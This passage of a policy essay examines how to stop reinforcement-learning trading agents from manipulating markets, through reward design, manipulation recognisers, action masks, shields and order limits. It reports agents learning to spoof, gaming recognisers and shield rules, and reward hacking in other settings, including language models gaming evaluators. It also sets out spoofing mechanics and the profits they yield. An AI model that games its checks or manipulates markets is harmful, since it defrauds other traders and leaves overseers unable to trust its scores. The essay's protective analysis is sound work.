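The larger problem is that an agent trained this way misjudges its trading costs. In the example book, it buys the 300 shares on offer at 100.01. A moment later the recording shows the same 300 shares again, so the agent learns that it can buy any quantity at 100.01 in small pieces. In a live market its buying would push the price up, so an agent whose main job is to buy or sell a large position cheaply would learn almost nothing useful from this training.

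Tsaknaki and colleagues give some idea of what errors about price impact can cost. They had a conventional program estimate the impact formula from 500 simulated orders and trade on its estimates. At the volatility where their learning agent made a profit, this program's average loss was about 500 times that profit. When it used 5,000 orders, it roughly broke even. The program was trying to exploit price impact, so an ordinary agent with the same wrong estimates would probably lose less.

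The protection may not last, either. Live prices respond to the agent's orders, so an agent that keeps learning while it trades can discover this effect. Even if it doesn't keep learning, the firm will probably retrain it on records of its own trading, which include the market's reactions to its earlier orders.

A better version of the duty would keep the cost of large orders and remove their lasting effect on the market. In the model of Tsaknaki and colleagues, the expected profit of a round trip is

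gain from lasting price changes − κ × (sum of the squared order sizes)

where κ sets the immediate cost of trading quickly. If the simulator has no lasting price changes, only the second term remains and every round trip loses money on average. The agent still learns that large orders are expensive. Provided that its orders also leave other traders' behaviour unchanged, it cannot learn to spoof.

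Honest firms' agents would still miss useful information about how their own orders affect the market. A trader with 30,000 shares to sell needs to know that displaying the whole order may drive buyers away, and an agent trained in this market would not learn this. It would also underestimate the cost of building up a large position. Firms that broke the rule would have better-informed agents, so the penalty would have to outweigh that advantage as well as any profit from manipulation.

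The duty should apply only to training, because EU rules already require tests for disorderly trading, and those tests need a market that responds to the agent. A firm could train the agent in a market that does not respond and test it in one that does, although the test would be only as good as its simulated traders.

### A duty to remove outside holdings from the reward

The benchmark experiments suggest a narrower duty to exclude from the agent's reward any contracts that pay according to a price it can influence. The manipulator's trades in those experiments would then count only as losses, so training should discourage them.

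A rule could specify this quite well, and an inspector could check the reward code against the firm's list of positions. The inspector would also have to check how the firm chooses between agents. If managers train ten agents and keep the one with which the whole firm earned the most, the outside holdings still influence which agent is used.

Rewarding an agent only on the shares it trades mainly causes problems for hedging. A bank that has sold options on an index may need to buy shares to offset its risk, but the agent would treat those purchases as an unnecessary gamble. The bank could have a separate system calculate how many shares it needs, and reward the agent for reaching that target cheaply. This would be somewhat less efficient, because the agent could no longer weigh the cost of a trade against the risk it removes.

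The rule should also cover how the agent's own shares are valued. The reward in the market-making example values them at the mid-price, so an agent with 10,000 shares gains $100 each time it pushes the mid-price up by a cent, even if it could never sell them all at that price. Mizuta avoided this by valuing leftover shares at the fundamental value, but in real markets that value isn't known. An average price from a later period would be harder for the agent to move.

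This duty has limited reach, since the agents studied by Mizuta and by Zhou and colleagues profited in the market itself and needed no outside holdings. But it costs most firms little and removes the motive for trading at a loss to move a benchmark.

### A duty to clean the training data

The third option is to remove manipulative episodes from recorded data before training. This could help when an agent learns by imitating past traders, since it would otherwise copy the spoofers among them. It could also help when a firm builds its simulated traders from recordings.

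The duty is hard to specify because someone has to decide which episodes were manipulative. García Arenas warns that the sequences in the Nasdaq model, though simple on paper, are hard to identify in practice. A manipulator can place the misleading order on one exchange and the genuine one on another, and market makers can take advantage of each other's sequences. A strict filter would also delete many honest cancellations, and an agent trained on the remaining data could learn to rarely withdraw quotes, which is dangerous for a market maker when news arrives.

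Even perfectly cleaned training data would leave the incentive to manipulate, because the pattern in the Apple table can arise from honest orders alone. An agent that can unbalance the order book can exploit that pattern without having seen a spoofer, and Mizuta's program had no recorded trades to imitate.

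## Writing the prohibition into the reward

The developer can train the agent in a simulated market that responds to its actions, rather than an unresponsive one, and change the reward so that manipulation no longer increases it. Tsaknaki and colleagues found that an agent rewarded only for cash learned to manipulate the market, and they concluded that firms need to design reward functions carefully.

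Such a reward needs a measure of manipulation that a computer can calculate during training. This is usually the score from a recogniser, a classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how closely a sequence of orders resembles manipulation. The developer can reduce the agent's reward as its score rises, or cap the average score and let the agent earn as much as it can within that cap.

### Profit minus a penalty

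With a penalty, the agent trains on

reward = profit − λ × manipulation score

where λ is the charge for a full point of score. (In the earlier market-making formula, λ was the charge for holding shares.)

Suppose an agent earns 120 in an average session by spoofing and 80 by quoting honestly. The recogniser flags spoofing with probability 0.9 and honest quoting with probability 0.05. Spoofing then brings a reward of 120 − 0.9λ and honest quoting brings 80 − 0.05λ, so honesty pays better once λ exceeds 40/0.85, or about 47. In general, a penalty deters manipulation if

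λ > extra profit from manipulating / difference between the two flag rates

The flag rates can matter more than the profit. If a variant of spoofing earns only 110 but the recogniser flags it with probability 0.3, λ must exceed 30/0.25 = 120 to deter it. If the recogniser flags some form of manipulation no more often than honest trading, no λ is high enough to deter that form.

A high λ also changes honest behaviour. Suppose the agent can quote more cautiously, at prices further from the market, and earn 75 without ever raising a flag. The table shows the reward for each strategy at two values of λ.

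| Strategy | Profit | Flag rate | Reward at λ = 50 | Reward at λ = 130 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 120 | 0.90 | 75 | 3 |
| Variant of spoofing | 110 | 0.30 | 95 | 71 |
| Honest quoting | 80 | 0.05 | 77.5 | 73.5 |
| Cautious quoting | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 |

A developer who knows only about ordinary spoofing might set λ at 50, and the agent would then use a form of manipulation that the recogniser flags less often. With λ at 130, the agent stops manipulating but also quotes cautiously, so other traders get worse prices. No value of λ makes ordinary honest quoting the best strategy.

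To choose λ well, the developer would have to know the profit and flag rate of every kind of manipulation the agent might find. In practice, developers use trial and error. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a neural network that needed seven full training runs before the penalty produced the required result. The paper also points out that a coefficient has no meaning by itself. A λ of 130 is a heavy penalty if the firm counts profit in dollars and an absurdly heavy one if it counts in millions. A regulator therefore couldn't set one value of λ for every firm.

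### A limit on the average score

The constrained version of the problem is to maximise expected profit subject to an expected manipulation cost of at most d. Here the cost is the recogniser's score. Developers usually solve the problem with a Lagrange multiplier, which is a λ that the training procedure adjusts as it goes. In symbols, they look for

max over policies, min over λ ≥ 0, of: expected profit − λ × (expected score − d)

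Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and updating λ. As *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, λ tends to rise when the policy breaks the limit and to fall when it doesn't. A simple update is

new λ = old λ + step × (measured score − d)

with λ never allowed to go below zero.

In this example, d = 0.1, the step is 10, and the agent is assumed to find the best of the four strategies in the table at each λ. Training begins with λ at zero, so the agent spoofs, and its score of 0.9 raises λ by 8. After three rounds λ is 24 and the agent switches to the variant. λ then rises by 2 a round until it reaches 118, where cautious quoting becomes the best strategy. The score is now zero, so λ falls to 117 and then to 116, where the variant is again the best strategy and using it raises λ back to 118. From then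 on the agent quotes cautiously in two rounds out of three and manipulates in the third, for an average score of exactly 0.1.

The method is working as designed. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) cites a proof that, given unlimited data, this approach converges to the best policy that meets the limit. In the example, that policy manipulates in a third of sessions and earns 86.7 on average, more than honest quoting does. The share of sessions with manipulation is always d/0.3, so lowering d to 0.03 cuts it to one in ten and lowering d to 0.01 cuts it to one in thirty, but it reaches zero only when d does. A developer may have set d above zero only to allow for false alarms, but the agent will use that allowance to manipulate if manipulation earns more. The law has no such allowance, since a single episode of spoofing can break the US ban.

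The mathematical guarantees also concern averages. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves that the long-run average cost meets the limit if the multiplier grows slowly enough, but notes that this does not bound the number of episodes that exceed the limit. It also gives an example in which the part of the system that predicts costs cannot detect one unsafe action. The multiplier then grows indefinitely, but the agent keeps taking the action because it has no information about which change would reduce the cost.

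Setting d to zero violates an assumption of the standard theory, that some policy scores strictly below the limit. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists this assumption among its conditions. Scores can't be negative, so no policy could meet it, and under the update above λ could only rise. In the example, the agent would end up quoting cautiously. If the recogniser gave every active strategy at least a tiny score, the agent would eventually stop trading.

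The constrained version still has one clear advantage for a regulator. Ramirez and colleagues argue that a firm can relax a penalty by lowering a coefficient, which looks like routine tuning, whereas others can check and contest a stated limit. For example, they can test whether the agent's average score is at most 0.01.

### An agent that learned to spoof, and then mostly didn't

*Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) tested whether a recogniser could steer a trading agent away from spoofing. The simulated market contained 1,000 slower traders and 10 fast ones. Half the slower traders placed orders at random around a private estimate of the share's value, and the other half traded whenever the market price differed from their estimate. The fast traders predicted short-term price changes from the order book, so false orders could mislead them.

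Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares, then placed false buy orders just below the best bid. While it waited for the fast traders to push the price up, it kept moving these orders so that they stayed near the market without being filled. It then sold its shares and cancelled the orders. Over 1,160 simulated days with various settings, spoofing was profitable at the fast traders' expense. The slower traders gained a little, presumably because the fast traders could no longer exploit them.

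To get examples for the recogniser, Byrd cut each trader's record from these simulations into blocks of 20 actions and labelled every block from the spoofing program as spoofing. This gave about 85,000 spoofing blocks out of 2.6 million. The final recogniser was a small neural network that used only two features of each action: whether it placed or cancelled an order, and whether the order was to buy or sell. In test data with about 17,000 spoofing blocks, it missed one and wrongly flagged 36 non-spoofing blocks.

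Byrd then replaced the spoofing program with a reinforcement-learning agent that could buy immediately, place a waiting buy order, refresh that order, cancel it, sell or do nothing. Its reward was the gain or loss when it sold its shares, minus a small charge for each message to the exchange. After ten simulated days of training, the agent was spoofing, although nobody had directed it to place false orders. Its average score from the recogniser was 0.755, compared with 0.842 for a fixed set of spoofing rules and zero for a fixed set of honest ones. However, with six actions and a few yes-or-no facts about the market to learn from, it had far less to search through than a real trading agent would.

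Finally, Byrd used the recogniser to guide the agent in two different ways. One was to change the reward for a profitable sale:

new reward = profit × (1 − score)

Unlike the subtracted penalty described above, this has no λ to adjust. In the worked example, it would reduce the score for spoofing to 12 and for honest quoting to 76, but the variant would still score highest, at 77.

The other way was to change the agent's choices. Before each action, the program added every possible action to the agent's recent history, scored the result and multiplied the action's estimated value by (1 − score). Actions that made the history look like spoofing therefore became less likely. (This works only for positive values, because shrinking a negative value makes an action more attractive.)

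The table gives average daily results in dollars. The last column is the average per fast trader, excluding the one closest to the exchange, which Byrd reported separately.

| Agent | Recogniser's score | Agent's profit | Result per fast trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rules | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rules | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learning agent, no guidance | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
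| Learning agent, changed reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learning agent, changed choices | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

Guidance cut the score by at least 90%, and the agent still earned about a third of its unguided profit. Guidance also removed the unguided agent's rare but very large losses, which Byrd thinks occurred when false orders traded by accident. The table gives the unguided profit for waiting orders of 2,500 shares. With orders of 1,500 shares, the unguided agent made $120,997, so a firm could lose considerably more than two-thirds of its profit by adding guidance.

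Byrd concluded that the guided agents made a high profit without learning to spoof, but the last column gives some reason for doubt. Each fast trader still lost about fifty times as much to a guided agent as to the honest rules. These losses were about 11% of those the unguided agent caused, which is close to the ratio of the scores. That is roughly what one would expect if the guided agents still spoofed, but about a tenth as often. They may instead have found a lawful use for waiting orders that also lost the fast traders money. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because neither of Byrd's honest agents (the fixed rules, and a learning agent that could not cancel orders) placed waiting orders. Byrd acknowledged that the study equates spoofing with a high score and that guidance can only inhibit behaviour that the recogniser detects.

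Later work supports the main finding. The agent in Warlick's *From Single to Multi-Agent AI Traders* (2024) used a neural network instead of Byrd's simple table of values and also learned to spoof, although it often found ways to profit without doing so. A newer type of recogniser reached 99.9% accuracy, but recognition took far more computation when several agents might be working together. *The Agentic Regulator* (Kurshan, Balch and Byrd, 2025) proposes placing a recogniser beside each model and adding others that examine the whole firm's orders, which could catch spoofing spread across several agents. This evidence all comes from simulated traders, although Byrd (2025) has since built a simulator that can also run learning agents against historical orders.

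### Labels without intent

Byrd could label every block correctly because the simulator recorded which program had sent it. A firm that builds a recogniser from real orders has no such record, and the orders alone don't show intent. People have to guess at intent when they label the orders, so the recogniser learns which patterns they call spoofing.

The labels also cover only manipulation that somebody has already noticed and understood. Among the earlier studies that Byrd reviews, one used days that Chinese regulators had named in enforcement actions, and another applied expert-designed rules to data from a Brazilian brokerage. Few past cases are likely to resemble those in García Arenas's model where the agent earns more if its large order trades, so a recogniser trained on past cases might not flag them. A spoofing recogniser would also be little help against trading that moves a benchmark,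 and collusion needs a different target because each firm's orders may look normal on their own.

Byrd's high accuracy is probably partly due to the simulation. A version of the recogniser that used only whether each action placed or cancelled an order did almost as well as the final one, so the simulation's honest traders must have cancelled orders in a very different pattern from the spoofer. Real market makers cancel most of their orders, so they would be harder to distinguish from a spoofer.

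However, the lack of intent matters less for a design duty than for a prosecution, because a rule can define a usually harmful pattern without referring to intent. The CFTC has stated that reckless trading is not spoofing. Byrd argues that if this means an agent's inadvertent spoofing is currently lawful, there is more reason to write down good practice for avoiding it.

### Training against an imperfect score

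An inaccurate recogniser causes more trouble in a reward than in ordinary surveillance, because training steers the agent toward whatever scores well, including behaviour the recogniser misjudges. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent does well on the measured goal and badly on the real one.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, explain how a measure can look reliable before training and fail afterwards. In one example, a few automated cars help to regulate traffic, with the real goal of reducing everyone's travel time. Average speed is a sensible substitute because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter travel times. But agents trained to raise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The score on the real goal fell from −2,280 under a model of ordinary driving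 to −57,380. In all five settings they tested, the substitute was correlated with the real goal under ordinary behaviour, but optimising it made the real result worse.

The same could happen to a recogniser with an excellent record on ordinary trading. Its accuracy was measured on the orders in its test data, but a profit-seeking agent moves towards unusual sequences on which nobody has tested the recogniser. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) attributes the problem to compression. A single number gives many different behaviours the same value, and training pushes the agent towards the easiest of them, whether or not they are acceptable. Byrd's recogniser, which ignored prices and quantities, would give a 10-share order and a 10,000-share order the same score.

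More capable agents may be more prone to reward hacking. In a set of coding tasks, *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found that reward hacking appeared only in language models above a certain size, once they could predict what the evaluator would accept. Byrd's agent was far smaller than these models, so its response to guidance is weak evidence of how a large model would respond.

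A penalty can work very well if the score measures exactly the right thing. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot on a sensor that counted clean-looking floor. The robot learned to cover dirt with rugs. Osei then charged it for each covered piece and for any dirt that it had picked up but not delivered by the end, and showed that

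sensor gain = dirt delivered + charged acts

in every possible run. The trained robot stopped covering dirt and delivered two pieces out of four. Yet its final run still included one charged act, a piece of dirt that it never delivered, even though the penalty was twice the gain from picking it up. That charge came only at the end of the run, and the training method gave less weight to later rewards. A trading agent whose penalty depends on an alert the next morning would have the same problem on a larger scale.

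No comparable equation exists for spoofing, because nobody can list every way of misleading other traders. Laidlaw and colleagues argue more generally that constraints only shift the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying the constraints.

Their own remedy is to keep the agent close to a base policy, a way of behaving that people already accept. Training then maximises

measured reward − λ × (distance from the base policy)

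where the distance compares how often the two policies reach each situation and what they do there. In the traffic example, this produced a real score of −1,150, better than ordinary driving. Comparing only the probabilities of individual actions worked less well, and in two settings it did not improve on the base policy at all. That distinction matters for spoofing, where each order is ordinary and the unusual thing is the situation that the orders create together.

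Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and train the agent for the worst real goal still consistent with the measured one. Their agents had better worst-case results than the earlier method's in every setting tested.

A trading firm could use an honest market-making program it already runs as the base policy. The mathematical guarantees in both papers would then cover only situations that this program sometimes reaches, so they favour refining an existing strategy over finding a new one. Many firms would see that as giving up the main benefit of machine learning. Someone would also have to establish that the old program was honest.

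A firm could also keep improving the recogniser during training. Kurshan and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a recogniser learned alongside a model that placed orders. Eventually, the model could avoid detection only by acting as an honest market maker. This is encouraging, but the recogniser there could learn from correct labels, which a firm training on real orders would lack.

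### A legal threshold for the score

Lawmakers could avoid defining manipulation by setting a limit on the score. Many countries similarly forbid driving above a certain blood alcohol level, which is easier to prove than impaired driving, though it doesn't always match how well someone drives. A rule for trading agents could specify a recogniser, a set of simulated sessions and a maximum score.

This largely solves the specification problem, since two engineers would calculate the same number. The details of the limit would still matter a great deal. Byrd's agent with changed choices had an average score of 0.043. If spoofing blocks score about 0.84, as the fixed spoofing rules did, and all other blocks score zero, that average corresponds to spoofing in about one block in twenty. A limit on the average would therefore allow an agent to manipulate when it is most profitable, as long as it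 behaved well most of the time.

A limit on every single block would be too strict. Byrd's recogniser flagged about 7 honest blocks in 100,000. A market maker that sends a million orders and cancellations a day produces 50,000 blocks, so at that error rate an honest one would break the limit three or four times a day. A workable rule would probably cap the share of blocks that score above a high threshold, with an allowance based on the recogniser's error rate for honest market makers. The allowance would not make the flagged blocks lawful, and the firm would still have to explain them.

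The regulator would also have to decide whether to publish the recogniser. If firms can train against it, its score will become less reliable for the reasons Laidlaw and colleagues give, but if they can't see it, they can't know whether they comply. The regulator could publish one recogniser for training and keep a separate one for inspections, built by different people from different examples. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats it as a sign of over-optimisation when the measured score improves while an independent assessment gets worse. An inspector could look for that pattern by applying both recognisers to versions of the agent saved during training, though this check would not reveal a fault that both recognisers share.

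A manipulation score also differs from an alcohol test because trading patterns change, partly in response to the rules, while drivers cannot change the test's chemistry. The regulator would therefore have to replace the recognisers regularly and say which agents must then pass again. A low score should not be a defence if the agent manipulates the market. Otherwise the threshold would protect the forms of manipulation that the recogniser misses.

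### What a rule could require

Byrd suggests that regulators recommend or require a group of recognisers for guiding trading agents. A rule that only required firms to include a manipulation penalty would achieve little, because a firm could comply by setting the penalty weight λ to 1. In the worked example, spoofing would then still have a higher reward (119.1) than honest quoting (79.95).

The rule should therefore require the trained agent to stay under a stated threshold in standard simulated sessions. The firm could choose how to achieve this, whether with a penalty, a constraint, closeness to an older program or some other method. It would have to keep the reward code and a record of every training run, including the values of λ or d it tried. An inspector could then see whether the firm had relaxed the penalty until the profits looked better. The inspector could also rerun a sample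 of the training to check that the code produced the agent the firm was using.

The firm should also report how much the agent earns with and without the manipulation term, and how much an honest program earns in the same market. In Byrd's experiment, the guided agents received nearly honest scores from the recogniser but earned about forty times as much as the honest rules, a difference that the scores alone would not show. An unusually high profit doesn't prove manipulation, but the firm should be able to explain its source. If the profit comes mainly from traders who read the order book, the inspector should examine the agent's cancelled orders before accepting the explanation.

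An authority could enforce these requirements fairly easily against a firm it already supervises, because missing records and a failed threshold are easier to prove than an agent's purpose. Some of the burden would fall on honest market makers, who would have to quote more cautiously to stay under the threshold. The regulator could estimate that burden in the same simulated sessions before setting the limit. Even a demanding threshold would leave some chance of manipulation in live trading, so for orders an agent must never send, the deployer needs a control that blocks the order itself.

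## Limiting which orders an agent can place

A firm can block an order at several points before it reaches the market. An action mask works inside the policy and removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses. A shield is a separate program that checks actions against a formal rule. A pre-trade limit applies later, at the broker or the exchange's gateway.

### Action masks

A policy network gives every possible action a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

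probability of an action = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all actions

*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that all score 1, so each has a probability of 0.25. To forbid the third action, the program replaces its score with a large negative number, such as −100,000,000, before converting the scores into probabilities. The probability of that action falls to almost zero, and the other three rise to 0.33 each. The training update then does not change the forbidden action's score, so the agent needs no experience to learn to avoid it.

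Blocking actions can work far better than penalizing them. Huang and Ontañón trained agents to gather resources in a simple strategy game where most possible commands are invalid. On the largest map, agents with a mask that blocked invalid commands averaged 40 points, while agents that lost points for invalid commands averaged 0.5 at best.

In trading, a mask could remove the action "offer 5,000 shares" whenever the agent has a small buy order waiting. A developer can also leave risky actions out of the action space altogether. The agent in *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) could have only one buy order and one sell order in the book, so it could not layer false orders at several prices.

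Byrd tested a much narrower action space, in which an agent could only buy immediately, sell or do nothing. With no waiting orders to cancel, it could not spoof, and its recogniser score was practically zero. It earned an average of $405 a day, somewhat less than the fixed honest rules and under 1% of what the unguided agent earned. Most of the unguided agent's extra profit presumably came from spoofing, so that difference is a poor measure of how much the restriction would reduce honest profits. The more serious drawback is that an agent without waiting orders cannot make markets.

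### Shields

A mask based only on the current state can allow an action that makes a later violation unavoidable. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) addressed this by adding a program that plans ahead. The engineer supplies a rough model of how the environment can respond and a rule written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing the order and timing of events. Before training begins, an algorithm uses the model and the rule to work out which actions could lead to a violation.

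In one example, a 100-litre water tank must never overflow. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule at that moment, but the tank could overflow before the valve is allowed to close again. The shield therefore blocks the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

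A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions, which works as a mask, or it can replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a probabilistic shield that calculates the risk that each action will eventually lead to a violation, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. It blocks actions whose risk is above a chosen threshold, or falls back on the least risky action if all of them are above it. When a shield replaces actions, the developer chooses the substitute, which is often to do nothing. In trading, doing nothing can be a poor substitute, because blocking a cancellation leaves the order exposed in the market.

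Alshiekh and colleagues proved that their shield prevents every violation and blocks an action only if it could lead to one. Both guarantees depend on an accurate model of the environment. A rule about the agent's own orders and fills needs only a simple model, although reports of fills can arrive late. A rule against causing misleading prices would need a model of every other trader. Pranger and Könighofer say that few reinforcement-learning projects use shields partly because environment models take effort to build.

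Speed is another obstacle. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shield for a two-player game of Snake that computed risks during play. Looking 17 moves ahead took up to a second, and the time grew exponentially with the number of moves it looked ahead. A fast trading agent would need a rule simple enough to work out in advance.

Borjigin and He (2025), in *Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits*, combined a learning agent with a shield and set hard limits on the agent's share of market volume, its prices and its trading with itself. These limits are easy to formalise because they do not depend on why the agent placed an order.

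### Pre-trade limits

A pre-trade limit rejects any order that exceeds a fixed number, so it needs no model of the market. It works the same way whether the order came from a neural network, a language model or a person.

Builders of language-model agents often leave out even basic limits. *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (2026) examined 22 systems in which language models could place options orders and found that only four calculated and enforced a maximum loss before entering a trade. The paper recommends putting such limits in ordinary code between the model and the broker, where the model cannot rewrite them.

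Limiting individual orders does little to restrict their combined effect. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) tested order controls in a simulated market. One scripted trader repeatedly placed six orders of 10 lots on one side of the book, traded two lots on the other side, then cancelled its remaining orders. A limit on the size of each order had no effect on the trader's results, but a cap on the total quantity waiting on one side turned its average gain of 22 into an average loss of 26 (in price ticks times lots).

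### An anti-spoofing rule, applied to two traders

A shield could enforce a rule like this: for one second after one of the agent's sell orders trades, the agent may not cancel a buy order of 1,000 shares or more, and the same applies with buying and selling exchanged. If the shield checks every quarter of a second, the first half of the rule in temporal logic is

G( sell_fill → ( ¬cancel_large_buy ∧ X ¬cancel_large_buy ∧ XX ¬cancel_large_buy ∧ XXX ¬cancel_large_buy ) )

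Here G means "at every step", → means "implies", ¬ means "not", ∧ means "and", and each X moves one step into the future. The formula has the same form as the valve rule and has no term for intent.

The table applies the rule to the spoofer from the example order book and to an honest market maker who bids for 2,000 shares at 100.00 and offers 2,000 at 100.01.

| Time | Spoofer | Honest market maker |
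|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Buys 500 shares at 99.99 while showing 15,000 false shares for sale | Sells 100 shares at 100.01 |
| 0.25 s | Tries to cancel the false orders, but the shield blocks this | Sees bad news and tries to cancel the bid, but the shield blocks this |
| 0.25 to 1 s | Waits while the price stays near 99.99 | Buys 2,000 shares at 100.00 from faster traders as the price falls to 99.97 |
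| 1 s | Cancels at no cost | Has lost $60 on the 2,000 shares |

The market maker earns $20 by buying and selling 2,000 shares at a one-cent spread, so one unlucky lock costs it the earnings from three such round trips. It would probably respond by quoting fewer shares or a wider spread.

The spoofer loses money only if the price rises during the lock. If it jumped to 100.05, buyers would take all 15,000 shares at an average of 100.03. The spoofer owns only 500 of them and would have to buy the other 14,500 at 100.05, losing $270 overall. A full cycle earns $15 and involves two locks, so spoofing would stop being profitable only if such a jump happened in about one lock in forty. In a calm market, jumps that large within a second are probably much rarer. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) models the same trade-off, in which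 a trader will not spoof if the expected loss from the false order being filled is too large compared with the expected gain on the genuine order.

Lifting the lock when the price moves against the waiting order would save the honest market maker its $60, but it would also release the spoofer in the only situation where the lock costs it money. The rule deters spoofing by making orders riskier to place, and honest market makers face that risk whenever they quote.

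A better approach is to stop the false orders from building up. Nandi and colleagues capped an agent's total orders on each side of the book at twice the typical quantity at the best price. In the example book that quantity is 300 shares, so the cap would be 600. This would prevent the spoofer from showing 15,000 shares, but it would also prevent the honest market maker from quoting 2,000.

In the simulations, the loss of trading volume depended heavily on the trader and the level of the cap. A cap of twice the typical quantity did not reduce a large market maker's volume, but it cut a more patient one's by 31%. A cap equal to the typical quantity stopped almost all trading by both.

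The protection was partial. Nandi and colleagues used search programs to look for order schedules that still gained from moving the price, and found some that their surveillance rules missed. The best schedules found under the looser cap gained roughly 40% less from moving the price than the best found without a cap. When only orders near the best price influenced other traders, the reduction was between zero and 24%.

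### Which abuses order limits can stop

Order limits work best against abuses that a program can detect by counting. A message-rate limit stops an agent from flooding an exchange with messages, and a size limit stops oversized orders. Caps on total quantity and on the number of price levels stop some layering.

A limit on cancellations is less precise. Nandi and colleagues' version rejected new orders from any account that had cancelled more than 90% of its recent orders, which reduced the large market maker's volume by 9%.

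They also tested limits on two language models, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, which they asked to make markets honestly. Neither model triggered a spoofing alert, but without limits Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 sessions. The limits stopped this by rejecting any order that would match one of the model's own. With the limits, the number of shares Sonnet both bought and sold fell by about 15%. Of Sonnet's 89 rejected orders, 63 would have occupied too many price levels and 16 would have traded with its own orders.

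After the limits were in place, Sonnet still sent orders that would have led to self-trading, but they were rejected, so self-trading alerts necessarily fell to zero. An inspector who looks only at alerts would miss these attempts, so the firm should record each rejected order and the reason for the rejection.

Some abuses don't require suspicious orders. For example, an agent that buys heavily at the close to raise a benchmark may send only ordinary orders and cancel none. The agent studied by Tsaknaki and colleagues also profited from real trades, so a cancellation rule would not have affected it. Capping an agent's share of trading near the close would help against benchmark manipulation but would hinder index funds that need to trade at the closing price.

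Limits also fail when no single system checks all the relevant orders. If an agent places a false order on one exchange and a genuine one on another through a different broker, neither broker's limits will catch the combination. *Spoofing in Equilibrium* (Williams and Skrzypacz, 2021) models spoofing across markets and discusses how much surveillance regulators should devote to it. A shield that covers the whole firm would partly solve this problem, but it could not check a partner's orders at another firm. Two market makers that have learned to keep their spreads wide are even harder to catch, because each sends small, genuine quotes that satisfy every limit.

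### Training with the shield on or off

A firm can add a shield after training or train the agent with the shield already in place. The second choice produces a different policy. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* compared Snake players over 1,000 games each:

| | Trained without a shield | Trained with a shield |
|---|---|---|
| Wins without a shield in play | 870 | 698 |
| Wins with a shield in play | 913 | 906 |

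With the shield active, the two agents did about equally well. Without it, the agent trained with a shield did much worse because it had never learned to avoid collisions. Penalizing it for each blocked move during training raised its wins without a shield to only 776.

Masks have the same effect. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask after training, the average score on the largest map fell from 40 to 17. Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* that training with a mask doesn't teach a network to recognize when an action is forbidden, because the mask removes forbidden actions from its choices. When they also trained a network to predict which actions were valid, it scored 43.2 using its own predictions and 43.9 using the true mask. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*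 (2022) suggests withdrawing the shield gradually during training as another remedy.

A trading firm should therefore assume that its agent is unsafe without the shield. If the shield fails, the system should stop sending new orders rather than let them through unchecked.

In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents trained with a shield outperformed agents that received one only after training, whose learned strategies could conflict with it. An agent that had learned to spoof might keep placing large false orders that the shield would not let it cancel, and end up with unplanned positions.

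But an agent trained with the one-second rule will learn to make as much money as the rule permits. If spoofing is still profitable after a one-second wait, training can produce an agent that spoofs while observing the wait. An agent can learn to game a shield's formula just as it can learn to game a recogniser's score. Firms should train with the shield on, but supervisors should not treat a lack of violations as evidence that the agent trades honestly.

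### Limits for everyone on the exchange

An exchange could impose similar limits on all its members, whether or not they use trading agents. No firm could then gain an advantage by building a less restricted agent, and nobody would need to inspect an agent's code.

The simplest version is a minimum resting time, during which nobody may cancel a new order. It has the same weakness as the one-second rule, and it affects honest market makers more often because it applies to every new quote, not only after a fill. They would lose $60 whenever the price fell three cents before they could cancel a new bid for 2,000 shares.

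A charge for cancellations could also hurt honest traders before it deters spoofers. The spoofer in the example cancels 30,000 shares to earn $15, so a charge of 0.05 cents per cancelled share would remove the whole profit. An honest market maker that cancels 20 shares for every share it trades would cancel 20,000 to buy 500 shares and sell them again, and would pay $10 on earnings of $5. An exchange could charge only traders with an unusually high ratio of messages to trades, but in Nandi and colleagues' tests, one such ratio flagged 22 of 100 sessions by an honest large market maker.

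Another option is to delay some orders at random. On the CLS Blue Sky Blog, Ladley, Oriol and Veryzhenko describe a simulation in which randomly delaying market orders (orders to trade immediately at the best available price) made spoofing less profitable without harming overall market quality. They caution that such results do not apply to every market.

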